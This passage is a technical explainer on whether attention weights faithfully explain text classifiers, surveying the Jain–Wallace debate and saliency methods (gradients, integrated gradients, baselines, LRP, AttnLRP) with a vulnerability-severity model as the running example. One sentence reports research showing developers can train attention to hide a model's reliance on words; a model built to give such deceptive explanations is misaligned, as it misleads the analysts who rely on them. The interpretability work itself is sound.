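| Hospital records, acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.40 means that attention and gradients put 70% of word pairs in the same order. On the baseball and hockey posts, they agree on barely more than the 50% of pairs expected by chance.

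Jain and Wallace admit that there is no agreed threshold for a good correlation, and that the order of a text's many unimportant words is mostly noise, which lowers τ for any pair of measures. Noise should affect every comparison equally, but the average τ between gradients and leave-one-out was over 0.2 higher than between attention and either of them, except on the sentence-pair dataset. Attention also agreed much better with gradients in the averaging model than in the recurrent one. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network is the problem, because each hidden state can contain information from every word in the text, while a display assigns that state's weight to a single word.

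These experiments don't rule out that the measures agree on the top few words and differ only on the rest. That would matter a lot for a severity display, which bolds only a few words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing. However, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) reports that Neely and colleagues (2021) concluded that agreement between explanation methods doesn't test their quality unless the right answer is known. Gradients and leave-one-out could both be wrong, and Jain and Wallace themselves say that neither is a ground truth. A low correlation is a reason to distrust attention, but it doesn't show which measure is wrong.

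### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights among the words in trained models, keeping the hidden states fixed. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention.

They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). For example, the model gave a negative film review a score of 0.01, where 1 is fully positive. The original weights highlighted "waste", but they found weights that highlighted "was" and still produced a score of 0.01. Shuffling the weights in this review typically changed the score by only 0.006.

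They measured how far apart two sets of weights are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search reached a divergence close to the maximum. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Changing the attention for these patients did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the record indicated the diagnosis.

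Shuffling attention weights can have so little effect because the hidden states in a recurrent network are often alike. Bastings and Filippova report that Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) observed this similarity in LSTMs. Suppose each hidden state is a single number and three words have the values 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a weighted sum of 2.00, and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 1.93. If the values were 5, 0 and 1, the same change in weights would move the sum from 4.1 to 1.3.

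The first of Wiegreffe and Pinter's two objections is that no trained model produced the alternative weights. A model learns its attention layer together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace separated the attention weights from the rest of the model and chose new ones for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, each with its own weight, and they had to keep only one number, the prediction, constant, so they were almost bound to find alternative weights that worked.

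The second objection is that attention may be "an explanation, not the explanation". For example, a CVE description might contain both "unauthenticated attacker" and "without logging in". Either phrase justifies Privileges Required: None, so a model could shift its attention from one to the other without changing its prediction. Jain and Wallace anticipated this case and replied that the model should then highlight both phrases. That seems right for an analyst, who would otherwise believe that the prediction depended on only one of them. But the reply doesn't support the premise that different attention weights should change the prediction, since the same prediction can have several true explanations. The objection is weaker for the film review in which attention moved to "was", because that word gives no reason to call a film bad.

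### Trained alternatives

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran their own tests on the classification datasets, apart from the tweets, using the same kind of LSTM. First they checked whether the models needed attention at all by training versions with equal weights for all words. They also trained "adversaries", complete models that learn to match the original's predictions while moving their attention as far away as possible. The adversary's training minimises

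(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the attention to change. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this has to work with one set of model parameters for all texts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect classifier. The adversaries in it are the best-scoring ones with an average divergence of at least 0.4.

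| Data | Learned attention | Equal weights | Adversary | Adversary's divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | not tested | not tested |

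Learning the attention weights made almost no difference on either news dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets from their later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Dropping them excludes some of Jain and Wallace's most striking results, including the near-zero correlations on 20 Newsgroups. The finding is also a problem for anyone who displays attention weights without checking whether the model needs them.

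The adversaries are harder to dismiss because they predict as well as the originals with quite different attention. Copies trained only to match the originals' predictions had attention divergences of 0.04 to 0.10. How far an adversary's attention can diverge without hurting its predictions depends on the data. On IMDb, an adversary with a divergence of 0.69 still had an F1 of 0.888, while on the diabetes records F1 fell to 0.645 at the same divergence. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate, but they concede that such alternatives exist and should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) add in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that developers can make attention understate how much the model uses a word, and BERT was among the models they tested.

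Attention weights can also vary between training runs when no one is trying to change them. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained their LSTM with eight random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting values. On SST the weights stayed much the same. On the diabetes records, the weights for patients without diabetes differed so much between seeds that the large divergences Jain and Wallace had found there look less remarkable. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found very unstable attention on the diabetes data, in both LSTMs and convolutional networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter treat this normal variation as the baseline for judging an adversary. It is also a problem for users, since two severity models that differ only in their seed could bold different words for the same CVE. Training a few copies with different seeds and comparing their highlights is an easy way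 to check for this.

### Using the weights in a simpler model

The best evidence in favour of attention comes from another test by Wiegreffe and Pinter. They built a simple model that processes each word on its own, and fixed how much each word counted towards the prediction. If the LSTM's attention weights identify words that matter, they should help this model too.

| Weights used in the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
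|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights the simple model learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the LSTM's weights beat both equal weights and the weights the simple model learned itself, though only narrowly on SST. The adversary's weights were much worse except on anaemia, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original. The attention weights learned in ordinary training therefore do seem to partly reflect which words are informative.

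However, this experiment tests whether the weights are useful to a different model, whereas a faithful explanation has to describe the model that made the prediction. The adversary's results even count against attention. On IMDb, the adversary trained with the same λ had an F1 of 0.905, yet its weights made the simple model worse than equal weights did. So an accurate LSTM can have attention weights that are a poor guide to which words are useful, probably because its recurrent part has moved the useful information to other positions. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, although it doesn't specifically encourage it.

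Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of other explanations does not count against it. They accept that Jain and Wallace's question is fair under the stricter standard of faithfulness.

### Erasing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that attention ranks the hidden states correctly, whatever words those states contain. Their method sets one or more attention weights to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and reruns the final layer. They applied it to topic classification on Yahoo Answers and to ratings of films, products and businesses from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp, with five or ten classes each.

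Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. Where it didn't, the two weights were usually close. This supports attention as an explanation of the prediction, but the changes were often tiny. In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts. In about 8% to 12%, the class changed only when the item with the highest weight was removed.

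Repetition in the text explains some of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, and any one of them is enough. To deal with this, Serrano and Smith removed items in order of importance until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four:

- attention weights;
- the gradient of the prediction with respect to each attention weight;
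- the attention weight multiplied by that gradient;
- random order.

Ranking by attention weight often beat random order but did much worse than either ranking that used gradients. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for over half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight was often slightly better still. The attention layer therefore contained information needed for a better ranking that the size of the weights did not reflect.

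The results depended heavily on how much the model mixed words before the attention layer. When a recurrent network had read the whole text first, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a very large share of the items before the prediction changed, even from texts with hundreds of words. They had to remove far fewer when each vector contained only a word and its two neighbours on either side. With no mixing at all, the number fell further, and attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. The attention weight on a hidden state is a reasonable guide to the importance of the corresponding word only when the hidden state mostly represents that word.

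The third premise is easier to defend than the other two because it concerns the model's own behaviour and doesn't rely on a second measure being right. It still depends on how importance is defined. Serrano and Smith looked only at whether the top class changed, so their test would treat an item as unimportant if it strongly raised the second-placed class but didn't move it into first place. For Privileges Required, the test could miss a word that brought the score for Low very close to the score for None. They also warn that they did not test multi-head attention or self-attention, the two main features of attention in BERT.

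### What carries over to transformers

The numbers above don't apply directly to a transformer classifier like CVSS-BERT, and there is reason to think they understate how well attention explains its predictions. An LSTM can classify text quite well with equal attention weights because its recurrent part already combines the words. In a transformer, attention is the only way for information to pass from one word to another. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), cites a similar distinction from Vashishth and colleagues (2019). In recurrent models that read a single text, attention only controls how much of each hidden state passes through, but this isn't true of self-attention. Attention as a whole clearly matters in a transformer, but that doesn't make an individual weight a measure of a word's importance.

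Some of the evidence on the first premise does come from transformers. In the DistilBERT sentiment model that Abnar and Zuidema examined, raw attention had almost no correlation with gradients. Lopardo and colleagues approached the question mathematically, using a transformer with one layer, several heads and no residual connection. They derived a formula for its gradients and an approximate one for LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Both formulas contain the term

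α_t × W v_t

where α_t is the attention weight of word *t*, v_t is its value vector and W is the final layer. This is the same product as in the earlier example with "allows" and "unauthenticated". It explains why attention often correlates somewhat with the other measures, since α_t is a factor in all of them.

Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation doesn't extend to deeper models. However, they trained a six-layer transformer and compared LIME with first-layer attention for a single negative review. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 if the signs of the LIME values are ignored. One review is very little evidence, but the result fits the idea that attention can reflect how strongly a word affects the prediction without showing the direction of the effect.

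The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Brunner and colleagues' proof that different weights can give the same output applies to BERT, but only for longer texts. Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which the attention pattern of one layer could be almost random while the transformer remained accurate. The task was an artificial language of nested brackets, which is very different from vulnerability descriptions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defends a corrected form of attention. It defines "efficient attention", a version of the weights that still forms a probability distribution but no longer allows several solutions for the same output. Replacing one efficient attention with another changed the predictions. This answers the objection about alternative weights for efficient attention, but not for a display of the raw weights.

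Serrano and Smith's finding about mixing is probably the one that applies best to transformers. A transformer mixes words in every layer, so the attention weights in its last layer should have the same problem. This is an inference from recurrent and convolutional models, and nobody in the original debate tested it on BERT's internal attention. The shuffling test would be difficult to repeat on BERT, because changing the weights in one layer changes the vectors that all later layers use to calculate their own weights.

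Bibal and colleagues note that attention is better at explaining a model's general behavior than its individual predictions. For example, Clark and colleagues found an attention head that links objects to verbs. That finding is useful to a researcher, but it doesn't explain to an analyst why a severity model gave a particular record Privileges Required: None.

### Attempts to make attention more faithful

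If mixing is the problem, giving the model some information about each word in isolation might help. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) tried this in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. An ordinary attention layer adds up the hidden states h_i, each multiplied by its attention weight α_i. They added a third factor:

c = sum over i of α_i × s_i × h_i

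A word's score s_i is the same in every text. In the simplest version, Lin-TaSc, the model learns one number for each word in its vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by that number and adds up the entries of the resulting vector to get s_i. A Privileges Required classifier could learn a large score for "unauthenticated" and a small one for "allows".

The method was tested on five datasets with five encoders (the encoder is the part of the model that produces the hidden states). One encoder was BERT with an extra attention layer on top. Each test removed words from the text itself, starting with the most important, until the prediction changed. The table gives the average share of words removed, so lower is better.

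| Encoder | Attention | Attention with Lin-TaSc | Attention × gradient | Attention × gradient with Lin-TaSc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59% | 46% | 52% | 29% |
| LSTM | 56% | 48% | 44% | 20% |
| GRU (another recurrent network) | 57% | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| Convolutional network | 45% | 47% | 27% | 16% |
| Each word separately | 41% | 43% | 17% | 15% |

Without the new score, BERT does worst in both columns, which is consistent with the idea that more mixing makes attention less faithful. Lin-TaSc helps the three encoders that mix the most but has little or no benefit for attention weights in the other two. Most of the improvement also depends on the gradient. When Chrysostomou and Aletras removed only the word ranked highest by attention alone, predictions changed slightly less often on average with Lin-TaSc than without it, although the rate for BERT rose from 4.8% to 6.2%.

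The method requires training a new model, so it can't explain the predictions of a severity model already in use. It also covers only the added attention layer. Chrysostomou and Aletras left the attention inside BERT to future work, so the 59% in the table isn't direct evidence about those weights, which most displays of a BERT classifier would use.

Other researchers changed the training instead. According to Bastings and Filippova, Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states more distinct. Removing highly attended items then changed predictions more easily. Forcing attention onto fewer words seems less promising. Bibal and colleagues cite Meister and colleagues (2021), who found that this generally reduced the agreement between attention and other measures. A display with only two words in bold looks clearer, but it can be a less faithful explanation of the prediction.

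### The case for saliency instead

Bastings and Filippova think the debate overlooked a simpler solution, which is to use saliency methods. People who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and saliency methods are designed to measure that. These methods calculate each input word's effect on a chosen output, usually through the whole model. An attention weight describes one step inside the model, where each word's vector already contains information from other words. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by how well it matches gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients that much could use them directly.

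They consider convenience a weak argument for using attention, because computing the gradient takes about one line of code and one backward pass, which is still very fast.

They limit their argument to developers who need to know how the model really works. They allow that attention may be useful for other purposes, and mention a study by Strout and colleagues (2019) in which attention trained on human annotations helped people complete a task faster. The argument also applies to a security analyst who uses the highlighted words to decide whether to believe a severity score of 9.8, because the analyst also needs those words to be faithful to how the model works. An analyst who only wants to find the relevant phrase quickly doesn't need that faithfulness.

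Lopardo and colleagues agree with Bastings and Filippova because gradients and LIME account for the final layer and can usually distinguish positive from negative effects. The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* predicted that the debate would not end soon.

The most serious reply is that saliency also has faults, several of which Bastings and Filippova concede. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Some saliency methods give unreliable results, and separate word scores can't show how words combine to affect the prediction.

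In Chrysostomou and Aletras's results for BERT, the faithfulness of saliency explanations depended heavily on the saliency method. Averaged over their five datasets and two types of attention layer, ranking words by gradient times input meant removing about 73% of the text before the prediction changed, compared with 59% for plain attention. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate gradient method, needed about 55%, and deleting words one at a time to rank them needed about 44%. All four figures come from models without the added word scores. Word deletion has an advantage because the test also deletes words. The two gradient methods don't have this advantage, and gradient times input did clearly worse than attention. Replacing attention with saliency therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful explanation.

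## Computing saliency from gradients

Gradient times input and integrated gradients both start from the gradient of an output with respect to the embeddings, though they performed very differently in Chrysostomou and Aletras's test. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. If the slope for one entry of the "attacker" embedding is 2, raising that entry by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. The methods differ in where they measure the slopes and in how they combine the hundreds of slopes for each word into one score.

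### From a prediction to one score per word

For a classifier like CVSS-BERT, the calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the output to explain. This can be the logit for one value of one metric, such as Privileges Required: None, or the difference between two logits, such as None minus Low.
2. Run the description through the model and keep the intermediate results (the forward pass).
3. Work back from the chosen output to the embeddings, multiplying the slopes of successive layers (the backward pass, or backpropagation). Each token then has a gradient vector as long as its embedding, which means 512 numbers in CVSS-BERT.
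4. Reduce each token's vector to one number.
5. Merge the scores of word pieces into scores for whole words.

When an analyst asks why the model chose None over Low, the output to explain is the difference between the two logits. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so this needs no new method. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) explained such a difference to look for bias in a DistilBERT model of film-review sentiment. Names such as "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the prediction towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" pushed it towards negative. A vendor's name could bias a severity model in the same way.

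Explaining the probability instead of the logit can make every word's gradient look tiny only because the model is confident. With two classes, the slope of the probability *p* is the slope of the logit difference times *p*(1 − *p*). If the model predicts User Interaction: Required with 97% confidence, that factor is 0.029. The factor doesn't change how a plain gradient ranks the words, but it can change the ranking from integrated gradients, which adds up slopes at many points, each with a different factor. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) left out the final softmax for all but one of the methods it compared.

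Word pieces are easier to merge with signed saliency scores than with attention weights. If "x" has a score of 0.6 and "ss" has −0.2, "xss" gets 0.4, the estimated effect of both pieces together. Unsigned scores can't cancel, so adding them gives long file paths the same unfair advantage as with attention weights. *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of sum to transformers that detect vulnerable source code, adding the token scores in each line and rescaling the line scores to between 0 and 1. The rescaling makes methods comparable but hides whether a line counted for or against the prediction.

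### Gradient norm and gradient times input

There are two common ways to reduce a token's vector to one number. If *e* is the token's embedding and *g* its gradient, they are:

Gradient norm = ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

Gradient times input = e · g = e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + …

Some people multiply the entries of *e* and *g* but then take the L2 norm of the products (the square root of the sum of their squares) instead of adding them. With embeddings of only two entries, the results look like this:

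| Embedding | Gradient | Products | Sum of products | L2 norm of products | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 2, −2 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| (2, −2) | (2, 2) | 4, −4 | 0 | 5.66 | 2.83 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 2, 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| (1, 1) | (−2, −2) | −2, −2 | −4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

A word with the embedding (1, −1) and the gradient (2, 2) is therefore either irrelevant or fairly important, depending on the reduction, because each measures something different. The sum estimates how the output changes when the embedding shrinks towards zero. Shrinking it by 10%, to (0.9, −0.9), lowers the output by 0.2 through one entry and raises it by 0.2 through the other, so the output stays the same. The gradient norm measures how much the output could change if the embedding moved in the most effective direction. A step of length 0.1 in that direction raises the output by 0.283,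 but there may be no word in that direction, in which case no edit to the text could produce that change.

The last two rows show a bigger problem for severity explanations. The word supports the chosen value in one row and counts against it just as strongly in the other. The sums are 4 and −4, but both norms are 2.83 in each row. If "user" lowers the None logit, a display based on norms can bold it as if it were a reason for None.

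Summing has its own weakness, because large positive and negative products can cancel by chance and leave a small, noisy total. But it is the only one of the three reductions that estimates an effect with a direction.

### Redundant words and integrated gradients

Neither reduction helps if the gradient itself is zero. Suppose a description contains both "unauthenticated" and "without logging in". Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the first and second phrase are present and 0 if not, and suppose the model's output is

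f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Either phrase alone brings the output to its maximum of 1. With both present, x₁ + x₂ is 2, which is above the point where the function becomes flat. A small change to either input doesn't change the output, so both gradients are 0, and so is gradient times input. An explanation based on these values would leave out both phrases, even though they are the only reason for the prediction. Deleting one phrase at a time would miss them too, since the other keeps the output at 1.

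This problem is called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a one-input version of the same function. Their solution, integrated gradients, measures slopes along the whole way from a neutral baseline to the real input. For an input *x*, a baseline *x′* and an output *F*, the score of entry *i* is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

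As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope for entry *i* along that line, and the method multiplies it by the entry's change from baseline to input.

In the example, the baseline is (0, 0), and the point at α is (α, α), where the function equals min(1, 2α). The slope with respect to each input is 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 after that, so the average slope is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Each input moves by 1 from the baseline, so each phrase gets a score of 0.5.

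The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly how much the output rose between the baseline and the input. This always happens, and the property is called completeness:

sum over i of IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

Along the line, the output is a function of α alone. By the chain rule, its slope at each α is the sum over all entries of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating that slope from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the output, and integrating each term separately gives the individual scores, so the scores sum to the total change.

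In a text model, each entry of each token's embedding gets its own score. Summing a token's 512 scores preserves completeness, but taking their L2 norm does not, and it also discards their signs.

Completeness does not guarantee that the method divides the total sensibly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3). On the line between the baseline and the input, x₁ is always the smaller value, so it gets the whole score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Yet setting either x₁ or x₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. If "no" and "authentication" worked together like this in a Privileges Required classifier, integrated gradients would highlight only the one with the weaker signal.

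The method guarantees that an input the function ignores gets a score of 0, and that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that it was the only method of its kind to satisfy a natural set of conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They provide four new sets of conditions, each of which does identify the method uniquely. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that all such results fix the class of methods in advance, so none of them makes integrated gradients free of assumptions.

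### Choosing a baseline for text

The most important assumption is the baseline. A black picture is an obvious choice for images, but text has no clear equivalent, so there are three common substitutes.

**Zero embeddings.** Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that replaces each embedding with zeros. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. They admit that an all-zero input doesn't correspond to any valid text. Using this baseline, they found that their question classifier relied on sensible phrases such as "how many", but also on the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

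Padding tokens fill up short texts so that the model can process several texts at once. Pintore and colleagues used them as their baseline. Models normally ignore padding, so a baseline made of it makes the model process tokens it has hardly learned to interpret.

During pre-training, BERT learns to predict words replaced by a special mask token, so it has some representation of a word that could be anything. But a severity classifier is usually fine-tuned on text without mask tokens, so its output for a text full of them may be odd.

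It makes sense to keep CLS and SEP in the baseline. They then stay the same along the line from baseline to input, so they get a score of 0 and the whole change in the model's output is attributed to the words. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly kept the start and end markers in their baseline for a translation model and replaced everything else with zeros.

The choice of baseline can change which word ranks first, even in a very simple model. Suppose each word adds a fixed amount to the None logit, a zero embedding adds nothing, and a mask token adds 2.

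| Word | Amount added to None | Score with zero baseline | Score with mask baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| unauthenticated | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| attacker | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| user | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The word "unauthenticated" has the largest score with the zero baseline, while "user" has the largest score by absolute size with the mask baseline, where "attacker" also changes from evidence for None to evidence against it. Neither result is an error. The scores on the right compare each word with a mask token, which is itself fairly strong evidence for None in this model.

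In this example, the order from most positive to most negative stays the same, but it can also change when words interact. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets a score of 0.5, but from a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores explain the prediction itself rather than its difference from the baseline's output. This is hard in a severity classifier because the probabilities for None, Low and High add up to 1, so at least one must be a third or more, even for a text without content. A model trained on unbalanced data will probably favour the most common value for such a text.

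For example, suppose a description has logits of 3 for None and 1 for Low, and the baseline has 1.2 and 0.9. None leads by 2 for the description and by 0.3 for the baseline, so the words' scores for the difference add up to 1.7. The remaining 0.3 is the model's preference for None without any words from the description. This preference is worth including in an explanation because it can account for a large part of a prediction.

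Halfway along the line between the baseline and the input, every embedding is a mixture that matches no token in the vocabulary. Sarpong and Commey warn that a model's gradients are unreliable in regions where it had no training data, and for text this applies to nearly the whole line. They describe an alternative that averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, which makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice but takes more computation.

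Comparing two or three baselines is a simple precaution. If "unauthenticated" ranks first with zero, padding and mask baselines, the choice of baseline hardly matters for that record. Otherwise, the explanation should name the baseline used.

### The number of steps and the completeness check

A computer can't measure the slope at every point on the line, so it uses *m* evenly spaced points and takes the average:

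IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × sum for k = 1 to m of ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂x_i

With one step and a zero baseline, the only point measured is the input itself, so the result equals gradient times input. In the example with the two redundant phrases, one step gives each phrase 0. Five steps measure the slope at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slope is 1 at two of these points, so each phrase gets 0.4, and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 21 steps, each phrase gets 0.476, for a total of 0.952.

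Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores to within 5% of the correct value, F(x) − F(x′), although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the two every time and adding steps if they don't match. Pintore and colleagues instead used Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which places and weights the points so that a smooth function needs fewer of them.

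The check catches numerical errors but not a bad choice of baseline. Both columns of scores in the mask example would pass it perfectly.

Each step takes a forward and a backward pass. With 50 steps and eight classifiers, one CVE record needs 400 of each, compared with eight of each for gradient times input. The roughly 100,000 CVE records of 2026 would need about 40 million of each. The extra computation hardly matters for an analyst looking at one record, since the model can process many steps at once.

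### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids the repeated passes. It starts with the chosen logit as the total "relevance" and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much they contributed to its value. In a linear layer, input *i* contributes x_i × w_ij to neuron *j*, where w_ij is the weight of the connection. If z_j is the sum of these contributions and any constant term, the rule is

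R_i = sum over j of (x_i w_ij / (z_j + ε)) × R_j

ε is a small number, with the same sign as z_j, that prevents division by zero. For activation functions, which change each number separately, the relevance passes through unchanged.

For example, a neuron with a relevance of 6 might have three inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −1, which add up to its value of 3. Ignoring ε, the inputs receive relevances of 6, 2 and −2, which add up to 6. LRP's central principle, called conservation, is that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. If it holds through every layer, the word scores add up to the logit.

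The shares can become extreme when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron's contributions are 3 and −2.9, its value is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 30 and −29. Setting ε to 0.1 halves the shares to 15 and −14.5, but they then add up to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost.

LRP needs no explicit baseline, but it can still fail under saturation. A network can compute min(1, x₁ + x₂) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. At (1, 1) the ReLU outputs 0, so the whole output comes from the constant 1. The rule above therefore assigns all the relevance to the constant and none to the two phrases. This basic version of LRP fails here in the same flat region where gradients fail, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with avoiding such regions. Sarpong and Commey list the basic version as equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without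 constant terms.

LRP's results can also depend on how a programmer has written the model. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product of 2, 3 and 4, using a common rule that splits relevance equally between two multiplied numbers. The total relevance is 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 and the others receive 6 each. Integrated gradients would give the same result for both versions.

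### Restoring conservation in transformers

Ali and colleagues showed that gradient times input can be written as a form of LRP, which let them check conservation in each part of a transformer. They found that conservation fails in two places.

One is LayerNorm, the normalisation step, which subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by its standard deviation. If R_in is the total relevance of the vector before this step and R_out the total after it, then

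R_in = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) × R_out

Var is the variance, and ε is another small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, about one millionth of the relevance gets through LayerNorm. This is because gradient times input estimates the effect of shrinking a vector, but LayerNorm then rescales the vector to a standard size, so shrinking it has almost no effect.

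BERT adds each token's word, position and segment vectors and then normalises the sum before the first layer, so gradient times input for the combined vector is almost exactly 0 for every token in any text. Integrated gradients also fail if the baseline sets the combined vector to zero. The output jumps at the very beginning of the line and stays the same along nearly all the rest, so no reasonable number of steps will capture the jump. The completeness check reveals the problem because the scores add up to almost 0. To avoid it, a developer can set only the word vector to zero, or measure the gradients after the first normalisation.

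Conservation also fails in the attention heads. A word affects a head's output through its value vector and through the attention weights, which depend on the words. Gradient times input counts both effects, so the total no longer matches the output's relevance. Some heads then have too much influence on the explanation and others too little.

Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in LayerNorm as fixed numbers during the backward pass. Both components then become linear, and gradient times input satisfies conservation for linear functions. In most software this takes only a call to a function such as detach() in each place, and it usually speeds up the calculation slightly. In their tests, the word scores then added up to roughly the output, with small deviations that they attribute to constant terms.

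The drawback is that the explanation treats the attention weights as fixed. A word gets no credit for making the CLS token attend to "unauthenticated" instead of "user", even if that is the main reason the word matters. Versions of the method also differ. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks, not in the feed-forward networks.

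### Explaining the attention weights too: AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP so that relevance would also reach the attention weights. The method keeps the treatment of LayerNorm, which they justify mathematically, and adds two rules.

When the model multiplies an attention weight by a value, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between them. In the earlier one-head example, "unauthenticated" contributed 0.40 to the None logit (a weight of 0.20 times a value effect of 2.0). AttnLRP assigns 0.20 to the weight and 0.20 to the value, whereas the method of Ali and colleagues assigns all 0.40 to the value.

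The weight's share then goes back through the softmax. If the softmax turns inputs x_i into weights s_i, and the weights have relevance R_i, the inputs receive

x_i × (R_i − s_i × sum over j of R_j)

From there the relevance continues to the queries and keys, again in equal halves. Some of it is lost at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues consider this correct, because softmax still gives every token an equal weight when all its inputs are zero, and no word is responsible for that weight.

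AttnLRP takes about as long as one backward pass and also gives relevance scores for neurons inside the model. The main difficulty is implementing it, since every operation in the network needs its own rule. Achtibat and colleagues offer a library, LXT, for common models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, a more general approach that applies the rules to the record of operations that automatic differentiation software already keeps. Less common models can still take extra work. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) had to write their own gradient methods because standard explanation libraries only partly supported DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT.

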